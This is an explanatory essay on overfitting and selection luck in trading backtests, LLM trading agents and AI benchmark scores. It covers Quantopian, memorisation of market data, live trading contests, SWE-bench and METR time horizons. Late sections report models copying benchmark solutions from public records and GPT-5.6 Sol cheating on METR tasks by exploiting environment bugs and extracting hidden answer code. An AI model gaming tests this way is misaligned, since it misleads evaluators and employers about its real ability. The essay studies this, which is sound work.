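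The fund's early results, both gains and losses, covered periods too short to be more than weak evidence. It returned 1.93% in the first quarter of 2016, against 0.8% for the S&P 500, and Harvard's *Crowdsourcing Alpha* reports that Fawcett thought the period too short to get excited about. The company launched its first crowd-sourced investment strategy in April 2017. By the end of that summer, 14 users' algorithms managed $88 million, including borrowed money. In November the Wall Street Journal reported a 3% loss since June.

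At first, each algorithm ran its own portfolio. Fawcett wrote in the company's May 2019 update that this required about 75% of the algorithms to be profitable in each period, which left very few that were good enough. If a period was a quarter, even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would be profitable in only 69% of periods. From August 2018 the company treated the algorithms as signals and combined them in one portfolio, which Fawcett said could work if 51% of them were profitable. By May 2019 it had allocated more than $200 million.

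Quantopian's fund stopped trading at the start of 2020. Campanelli's *Quantopian shuts its doors, co-founders join Robinhood* reports that the company announced in February that it would return investors' money after the fund underperformed. The free platform closed on 14 November, and the founders joined the broker Robinhood.

People who knew the business gave several explanations. Quantopian said that conditions had been difficult for strategies like its own and that its requirements had been too narrow. Bloomberg Businessweek quotes a consultant who thought the users had too little skill, and a person familiar with the matter who said that many strategies could handle only small amounts of money. The company's plan to sell its software to financial firms had also had little success. The rival vendor QuantRocket blamed overfitting, arguing that a buyer who cannot read a strategy's code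 cannot tell whether its results come from a real edge or from luck.

QuantRocket's argument has some merit, because with more than 12 million backtests on the platform, many good results were certain to be luck. But when Quantopian chose algorithms, it could also see their positions and how often their authors had tested them, and it knew from its study of 888 algorithms that backtested Sharpe ratios predicted little.

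The closure of Quantopian's fund is evidence that the business as a whole, including its screening, trading constraints and costs, did not earn enough to continue. It is weak evidence about the six-month rule. The company said it had run its market-neutral strategy for two years, and a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would trail government bills over a two-year period about 24% of the time. To judge the rule, we would need the later returns of every algorithm that met it, including those the fund turned down, and Quantopian's announcement of the closure did not include them.

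### What to write down before the trial

An investor who sets the terms of a trial after seeing its results can justify almost any decision. The plan should therefore fix the trial's length, the expected range of results and the stopping rule in advance, and someone other than the strategy's author should keep a dated copy.

How long a trial should run depends on what it has to find out. Four hundred trades may be enough to measure trading costs, but detecting a moderate edge takes years. Anyone planning a six-month trial should state in the plan that it tests the program and the costs, and that the case for an edge rests on the earlier evidence.

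The expected range should start from the discounted Sharpe ratio, not the backtested one. Suppose a backtest showed 1.0, the investor expects 0.5 live, and the strategy has a volatility of 10%. The plan for six months and 400 trades might contain these figures:

| Measure | Expected | Normal range | If the result is outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return above government bills | 2.5% | −11% to 16% | Stop if below; look for errors if above |
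| Volatility, per year | 10% | 8% to 12% | Check position sizes and the risk model |
| Cost per trade | 0.10% | 0.05% to 0.15% | Recalculate the expected return |
| Trades that differ from the backtest | None | None without a known cause | Pause until someone finds the cause |

A worthless strategy would usually return between −14% and 14%, so a return inside the normal range is no reason to invest more.

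The stopping rule limits losses but is a poor test of skill. A 5% loss limit would end the trial within six months for about 36% of strategies with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 48% of worthless ones. A 10% limit would stop 9% of the former and 16% of the latter. Investors should set the limit by how much money they can afford to lose. They should also write down how much to add if the strategy never reaches the limit, after how many trades, and at what measured cost per trade to stop adding.

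## Judging strategies found or traded by AI systems

Some trading programs now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to generate strategies, and then backtest each one. Others, which developers call trading agents, use a model to choose what to buy and sell based on prices and news. Both uses make the results harder to judge.

An automated search can run many trials before a person sees any result. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gencay describes a program that proposes a strategy, backtests it, uses the result to propose another, and finally presents the best one. A search through a hundred candidate strategies took 28 to 80 minutes and cost about $1.80 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The best of a hundred independent worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 on five years of data, so a search costing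 less than two dollars can produce a backtest this good by luck.

The other problem is that a model's training text, which runs up to a date called the training cutoff, describes what markets did in the years a backtest covers. A model with a 2026 cutoff that makes a simulated trade in March 2020 may have learned from that text that shares hit their low on 23 March and then recovered. Xu and colleagues point out that giving the model only documents from before the simulated date does not show that it lacked knowledge of later events. An investor can't find this form of look-ahead by checking the code or the data file.

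### How much models remember

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual American stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

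To test whether such memory inflates trading results, *Profit Mirage* (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o and compared their performance before and after the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023. All five did much worse afterwards. The Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents fell by 56%, although the paper describes its design, in which several AI analysts work together, as less exposed to memory than the others.

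The paper concludes that the agents were recognising patterns from their training data. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate memory from ordinary overfitting. The bank strategies that Suhonen and colleagues studied lost 73% of their Sharpe ratio after launch, and most predate language models. FinMem, one of the five agents, also had a setting that its developers chose using test data from before the cutoff.

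A better comparison keeps the market period fixed and changes the model. *TradingMoE* (2026) tested its trading system on 2025 cryptocurrency prices with two Alibaba models. One came out in September 2024, so its training data could not have covered 2025, and the other came out in March 2026. The difference in performance was modest, and much smaller than the system's lead over its competitors. The newer model could have benefited from memorized information about 2025 and from greater ability, so the small difference suggests that neither mattered much in this test. Both models were small, though, and larger ones may memorize more.

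### Hiding names and dates

Researchers also disguise the data to try to keep AI systems from relying on memory. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a stock-trading benchmark that hides identities at four levels, and reports that the results of ten attempted attacks on the disguise supported its effectiveness. The disguise changed both how the agents traded and how well they scored.

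News is harder to disguise than prices, because the events in a story can reveal which company it is about. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* removed names, dates and price moves from news about S&P 500 companies. Commercial models could still pick the right company out of four from the same sector 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%.

A model can recognise a company without having memorised its share price. The commercial models in that study came out in October 2026, after the test period of January to July 2026, so their training data might have included the outcomes. Yet their readings of the morning's news had almost no correlation with how the shares moved after the market opened. The readings correlated with the overnight move, at 0.074 to 0.077, but a trader who buys at the open is too late to profit from that.

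News also makes it easier to introduce ordinary look-ahead by accident. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good results and sells it short after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

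The safest evidence comes from dates after a model's release, because nobody can train a model on events that have not happened yet. But this leaves a short record. By November 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had about nine months of data after its cutoff, and the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over nine months is about 1.2. An older model has a longer usable record, and replacing it means starting a new one, so an investor may have good reason to prefer it to a newer model that performs better in tests.

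### Retesting published agents

The original tests of many trading agents were also very small. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) list one test of three stocks over three months and another of eight stocks over eight months. They first repeated FinMem's test on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023, using two versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the Sharpe ratios.

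| Stock | FinMem, as originally reported | FinMem, retested with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, retested with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The retest may differ from the original in its trading costs as well as its model, because the earlier studies left out details such as the exact costs. Memory should have helped GPT-4o, since the whole period came before its training cutoff, but on average it did slightly worse than buying and holding. The original result for Tesla was also weak evidence of skill, because a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 over six months gives a t-statistic of only about 1.9, and Tesla was the best of the four stocks.

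Li and colleagues then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They chose stocks by fixed rules and included companies that had since left the market. On 91 stocks picked at random, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for FinAgent, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding. On 84 stocks picked for strong recent returns, it was 0.03 for FinMem, 0.10 for FinAgent and 0.38 for buying and holding. FinAgent earned more than buying and holding on this group, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower.

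These are averages of results for single stocks, so they understate the results a diversified portfolio would have. The comparison with buying and holding is still fair, because Li and colleagues averaged both the same way. They found that the agents held too little in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

A model tested on recent data can still disappoint in this way. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* describes a model that its researchers trained to predict share price moves from news and tested on two quarters of 2025. The average daily rank correlation between the predictions and the moves was 0.055 in one quarter and 0.065 in the other. The researchers then froze their analysis plan and opened the data for January to July 2026 once. The correlation fell to 0.020, with a t-statistic of 1.7. In a later exploratory analysis, they picked trading conditions that had produced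 Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the 2025 quarters, but these conditions failed in 2026.

### A search through a hundred strategies

Gencay's August 2026 paper examines the search problem using a complete record of trials. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large American stocks, guided by a rotating list of hints such as momentum or low volatility. The program rejected one as invalid and backtested the other 99 on data from 2017 to 2021. A few comparison strategies brought the log to 102 trials.

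The best strategy ranked stocks once a month by recent price moves and unusual trading volume, and bet on reversals. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal weights. Given the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, the best ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21. The resulting deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95.

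In the held-out years from 2022 to 2025, the strategy returned 4.7% in total with a Sharpe ratio of 0.18, while buying and holding returned 40.8% with a ratio of 0.60. The 95% interval for the strategy's ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14. The held-out data are therefore inconsistent with the backtested ratio of 1.69, but they do not show that the strategy is worthless, because a true ratio of 0.6 would also fit.

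The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was only 0.01, which did not indicate a problem. Gencay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could still rank high even if it stopped making a profit. Adding very poor rules to the moving-average example lowered its PBO in the same way. The PBO was also calculated only from 2017 to 2021 data, so it could not reflect the pattern's disappearance in 2022.

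Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5. The best strategy it found had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design period and −0.33 afterwards, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and a probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) of 0.51. In a separate test on 39 exchange-traded funds, the PBO was 0.80, and the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

Some rejected strategies did well. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, of 18 trials each, all chose strategies that trade when prices break out of their usual range. These strategies had deflated Sharpe ratios between 0.15 and 0.29, but their Sharpe ratios on the held-out years were 0.59 to 0.70, about the same as buying and holding. Because all five searches chose the same kind of strategy on the same data, their results should count as little more than one success.

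### Putting the correction inside the search

In the August paper, the program applied the correction only after the search. In November 2026, *Can a search hold its own bar?* applied it during the search. After each backtest, the program calculated the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, given the trials so far. It accepted a new strategy only if its ratio exceeded both this threshold and the best ratio accepted earlier. At the end, the program checked the winner again and, if the winner failed, reported that it had found nothing it could certify.

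Gencay ran 53 searches, most with a budget of a hundred candidates, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The program certified nothing in 36 of the 37 searches with the threshold. The 16 searches without it had no way to decline, so all of them reported a strategy. On held-out data for American stocks, the strategies from these 16 searches had a median Sharpe ratio of −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 5.

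The one certified strategy had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 1.54. All 53 intervals included zero. They were so wide that a moderate edge could have gone undetected, so the results do not show that the threshold rejected only bad strategies. Gencay did not plant a strategy with a known edge to measure how often the threshold would reject a good one.

The threshold was lenient in that beating the expected best corresponds to a DSR above 0.5, not 0.95, and the August winner would have passed the final check because 1.69 is above 1.21. Searches through a hundred independent strategies with true ratios of zero would beat this threshold about 43% of the time, but Gencay's searches did so only 3% of the time. This is probably partly because many candidates lost money after costs, which lowered their average and widened their spread, so the formula set the threshold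 too high.

A version that stopped early led to the same verdict for about $0.10 per run instead of $1.80. It ended the search once the threshold had been at or above the best result for three trials in a row, which happened after eight or nine trials in all three runs.

Both papers are preprints by the same independent researcher. They used GPT-4.1, an old model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range one. Stronger models may find better strategies, and may also be better at exploiting a weakness in the threshold.

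### Why mediocre near-copies lower the threshold

A search can lower its own threshold by testing more mediocre strategies. The threshold is the spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of trials, N. Gencay shows what happens when the program adds one strategy whose ratio equals the average so far:

1. The new strategy adds nothing to the sum of squared differences from the average. The variance was this sum divided by N − 1, and it is now the same sum divided by N.
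2. The spread is the square root of the variance, so it falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). With 100 trials, that is 0.50%.
3. The factor for the number of trials grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so it rises by a fraction of about 1/(2N × ln N). With 100 trials, the exact formula gives 0.14%.
4. The threshold therefore falls by about 0.36%. In general, the fall is approximately 1/(2N) × (1 − 1/ln N), which is positive for three or more trials.

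In the earlier example, 100 trials over five years with a spread of 0.447 gave a threshold of 1.13. Adding 30 strategies with average results lowers the spread to 0.392 and the threshold to 1.03. A strategy with a ratio of 1.08 would then pass, even though the search had found no better strategy.

With 100 trials, adding a strategy lowers the threshold if its ratio is within about 0.85 standard deviations of the average. The easiest way to produce many such strategies is to make small changes to a mediocre one. Adding copies of the winner raises the threshold, because their ratios are far from the average and widen the spread.

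Gencay proposes two defences. The first is a minimum spread, set before the search begins, which limits how far the threshold can fall. He set this minimum at about 0.35, based on earlier searches. The second is a threshold that can rise but never fall. This removes the benefit of adding mediocre strategies, but it discourages trying unusual ones, because an extreme result, good or bad, can raise the threshold permanently.

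Gencay tested the defences by inserting 30 near-copies with average scores into each of 12 recorded searches. The ordinary threshold fell by a median of 0.18. The threshold with the minimum spread fell by 0.05, and the one that could only rise did not fall.

There is little evidence yet that models exploit this weakness on their own. The median share of GPT-4.1's strategies that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when it could see the ordinary threshold, 65% when it saw only the backtest results, and 64% with the threshold that could not fall. Each median comes from three searches, so the differences may be chance. The two main results also hardly depended on the minimum spread, which affected only 5 of the 37 searches.

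The many near-copies also mean that a hundred trials contain far fewer independent ideas. The paper's summary gives a figure of "6 to 8" effectively independent return streams, based on effective rank, which estimates how many separate patterns account for the variation in the trials' returns. Its main table uses a different measure, the effective number of trials based on average correlation, which gives 10 to 32 for the searches that ran to about a hundred trials. Neither range is correct for every purpose, and quoting only "6 to 8" makes the searches look narrower than the other measure does.

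### Live contests

A live contest avoids the memory problem because nobody knows the next day's prices. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the American company Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Alpha Arena gives each model real money to trade without human intervention and publishes the results.

In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, from October to early November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports that Qwen and DeepSeek made a profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 lost money, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half of theirs. The two profits are no evidence of skill, because at least two of the six models would make a profit 89% of the time if each had an even chance and the results were independent.

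In a later season, eight models competed in four separate two-week contests. They again received $10,000 per contest, this time to trade American technology stocks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Under one set of instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

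If the results were independent and each had an even chance of being profitable, six or fewer profits out of 32 would occur only about 0.03% of the time. The true probability is higher because the models traded similar stocks in the same weeks, so their results were not independent. Still, the size of the loss makes bad luck alone an unlikely explanation. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that the models mistimed their trades, chose the wrong position sizes and traded too often. One contest also required the models to take large positions with borrowed money (high leverage), which magnifies losses.

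The contests are even weaker evidence of which model is best. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from two weeks of trading has a standard error of about 5, so the best of 32 independent entrants without skill would show a ratio above 10 on average. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 trading contests, each with at least one profitable model. This is also little evidence of skill, because more than 99% of contests would have a profitable model if they had eight independent entrants, each with an even chance of making a profit. Business Standard reports that the median model made money in only two of the 11.

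Academic live tests have run only slightly longer. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models on American stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Its test lasted 50 days, according to Wang. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which gives every agent the same starting capital and lets it trade once a day. The arena had been running for two months at the time of the paper.

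TradingMoE's developers report that their system beat the alternatives they had selected in three months of paper trading, from April to June 2026. This is the most favourable live result among these tests, and it cannot be explained by the model having memorised market outcomes. But the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 2 over three months and about 2.4 over two months, so none of these tests is long enough to establish an edge of realistic size.

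### Separating skill from luck and market exposure

A live contest cannot be rerun, so Wang built a backtest that can repeat the same period many times. He gave agents $100,000 of simulated money to invest in up to ten of 56 large American stocks, and they made decisions every fifth trading day. The backtest covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Wang showed the agents the real company names in some runs and disguised them in others.

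Wang ran six models a total of 91 times. When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in a random setting, their returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 was 8.7 points, so one run per model is not enough to rank them reliably. In 2026 no model averaged more than 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%.

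He then separated out the part of each return that came from exposure to the whole market and to styles such as momentum, which an investor can buy cheaply through funds. He attributed the rest, which investors call alpha, to the agent's choice of stocks. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but that alone is weak evidence against skill, because the standard error for a single run was about 7%. The average is better evidence that these agents had no useful skill at picking stocks.

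The 2020 and 2022 periods came before every model's training cutoff, so the models could have drawn on memory. When Wang asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the stock moves of 2022 well, but its alpha that year was −3.0% in the disguised runs. During the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low. At least in this design, remembering past prices did not make the agents trade well. This makes memory hard to correct for, because agents given a different prompt might use it better.

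Like Gencay's papers, this is a single-author preprint, and its tests did not include the largest models. In its tests, the agents also followed instructions reliably. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced its average share in stocks by 30 percentage points. An agent's results therefore depend heavily on the rules its builder writes, and each new wording is another trial. An investor considering an AI trader should ask for the results of every combination of model, prompt and random setting that the builder tried, including those tried before the current version.

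## How well AI agents' test scores predict their performance in use

Companies choose AI agents for other kinds of work much as investment firms choose trading strategies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, for example to find and fix a fault in a program. Its developers run many versions through an evaluation (a test before or outside real use) and keep the one that scores best. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run and score in the same way.

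An AI agent's test score can mislead a buyer for some of the same reasons as a backtest, but those reasons contribute different amounts of error. Luck in choosing the best version usually adds only a few points to the score. Larger errors occur when the model has seen the answers, when test conditions differ from those in use, and when the test is easier to pass than the real job is to do.

### The best of twenty versions

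Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 tasks, and each version would succeed on 70% of all tasks of that kind.

1. A score on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.
2. The formula for the best of many trials puts the best of 20 about 1.90 standard errors above the average.
3. The expected best score is therefore 70 + 1.90 × 4.6, or about 79%.

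On new tasks, the winner would succeed about 70% of the time, like the others. The 79% is the expected best score if the versions fail independently. Versions of one agent tend to fail on the same tasks, and with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the expected best drops to about 76%.

Usually some versions are better than others, so testing helps the developer find a good one. The table compares 20 equally good versions with 20 whose true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Errors are again independent.

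| Number of tasks | Equal versions: best score | Equal versions: winner's true rate | Unequal versions: best score | Unequal versions: winner's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 70% | 83% | 77% |
| 500 | 74% | 70% | 80% | 79% |

This problem is much milder than the one investors face. The best of 100 worthless strategies can show a Sharpe ratio above 1 and then earn nothing, while the agent that scored 79% still succeeds on 70% of tasks. A developer can also write 400 more tasks and run them within days, whereas an investor has to wait for new market prices.

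### Choosing which score to publish

Selection also occurs when companies choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

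To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The scores of the identical copies had 95% intervals of about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points. By the same formula as before, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in simulations, but their figures differ. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while their main text reports about 50 points from twenty. Gains that large must come mostly from real differences between the simulated versions.

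A company that picks and releases a version voters really do prefer has not misled anyone about its popularity. However, the luck in that version's score is still overfitting, and the private tests put rivals with only one entry at a disadvantage. The score is of little use to a buyer if the company releases a different version, and Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the tested and released versions would match.

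They also found overfitting that does not depend on luck. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They mainly recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, so that readers would know how many versions were tried, a count that investors rarely get for trading strategies.

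### Earlier tests on new data

Two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than one might expect from years of testing on the same data. One of them, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, examined programs that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers had been tuning such programs on two public sets of images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets from the same sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could.

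Every program did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They considered three causes:

- sampling error, which could explain only about one point on a test of 10,000 images
- an adaptivity gap, the part due to tuning on the old test images, which corresponds to backtest overfitting
- a distribution gap, the part due to the new images being harder in some systematic way.

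Later programs lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones did. If tuning had caused the fall, they should have lost more, because their designers had seen more results on the old test. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, so a program that scored 80% on the old images scored about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 70% scored about 58%. The ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also got almost exactly the original accuracies when they tested on only the easiest of the new images. Harder images are therefore the better explanation for most of the drop, though a small amount of overfitting is still possible.

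Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants repeatedly see their scores on one part of the hidden data, and a separate part, used once, decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt had designed the Ladder for contests like these. Roelofs et al. compared the results on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

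The programs' rankings stayed similar on the new test partly because their accuracy differed so much. It ranged from 21% to 83% on the original ImageNet test, with a margin of error well below one point, so nearly all the differences were real. On Quantopian, six months of results depended mostly on chance, and backtested Sharpe ratios barely predicted them. Other traders can also compete a strategy's profit away, whereas classifying photographs doesn't change them.

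These findings are outdated in one important respect, because today's language models learn from huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's tasks and answers. The image programs learned from a fixed set of pictures that did not include the test images.

### Public answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used tests of coding agents, shows what can go wrong. It has 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. For each task, the agent gets a description of a bug that programmers have already fixed and writes its own fix without seeing theirs. Its fix must then pass hidden tests, most of which the programmers wrote for their own fix.

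OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes from memory, which developers call contamination. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do this. In another task, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

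GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Those tasks alone account for about 6 points on the benchmark. OpenAI did not measure how much contamination raised scores overall.

Contamination can inflate the score of even the first version a developer tries, so it resembles look-ahead more than overfitting. The same is true of a trading model's memory of past markets.

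Faulty tests can make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct work, for example because it lacked a function name that the task description never gave. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the fault rate does not apply to the other 362. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If a model could not solve any of them honestly, its score could not exceed about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

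According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI had some incentive to retire this benchmark because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. However, the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken.

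Most of the faults, such as tests that check for details the task doesn't state, make good work fail. Others let incomplete work pass, and the engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks. That leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that should lower scores, so a score much above 75% would be surprising if models passed only by doing the work properly. The best score was above 80%, which suggests that models had some other way to pass the faulty tasks.

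According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test for that reason. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from those records or from the public web, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

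Copied solutions accounted for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't copy. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks anyway, unless it remembered the answers from training. Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount, so the leak seems to have raised both scores without changing their order much. This evidence is second-hand and covers only two models, but it fits the 2019 pattern, in which scores were too high but rankings were still informative.

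### One model, two harnesses

A score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

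| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness.

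OpenAI had described the reason in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found the same effect with Astra.

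OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so the standard harness understated the performance a customer would get on this kind of task. A backtest with unrealistic trades, by contrast, usually overstates live performance. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is not overfitting, because the settings were not designed for these games. A developer who tried many harnesses on the same games and kept the best one would be overfitting.

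ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike. Those scores are useful to a buyer comparing models, but a buyer deciding whether to use one product needs a test with that product's own settings. Comparing a score from one kind of test with a score from the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

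### Scoring a model that cheats

Scoring rules can matter even more than memory settings. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

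| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest counts work the model did not do, like a backtest that includes trades nobody could have made. The middle one lacks data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The lowest, which follows METR's usual method, is the most useful to an employer who would reject cheated work. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

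Selection luck can't explain a range this wide, and testing on more tasks of the same kind would not narrow it. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an agent may cheat more often or less often in use than in the test.

### Whether project maintainers would accept the code

Work that passes a test without cheating may still not be good enough for the people who need it. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgement of four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

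Maintainers are strict and not always consistent. When METR resubmitted human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 points below the test score before the adjustment and about 24 points below after it. The maintainers rejected some fixes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was badly written.

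The automatic tests check only part of what a maintainer wants. This gap is closer to the one between a strategy's returns before and after costs than to overfitting, because new tasks with the same kind of tests would probably show a similar gap. METR also warns that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can revise rejected work. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

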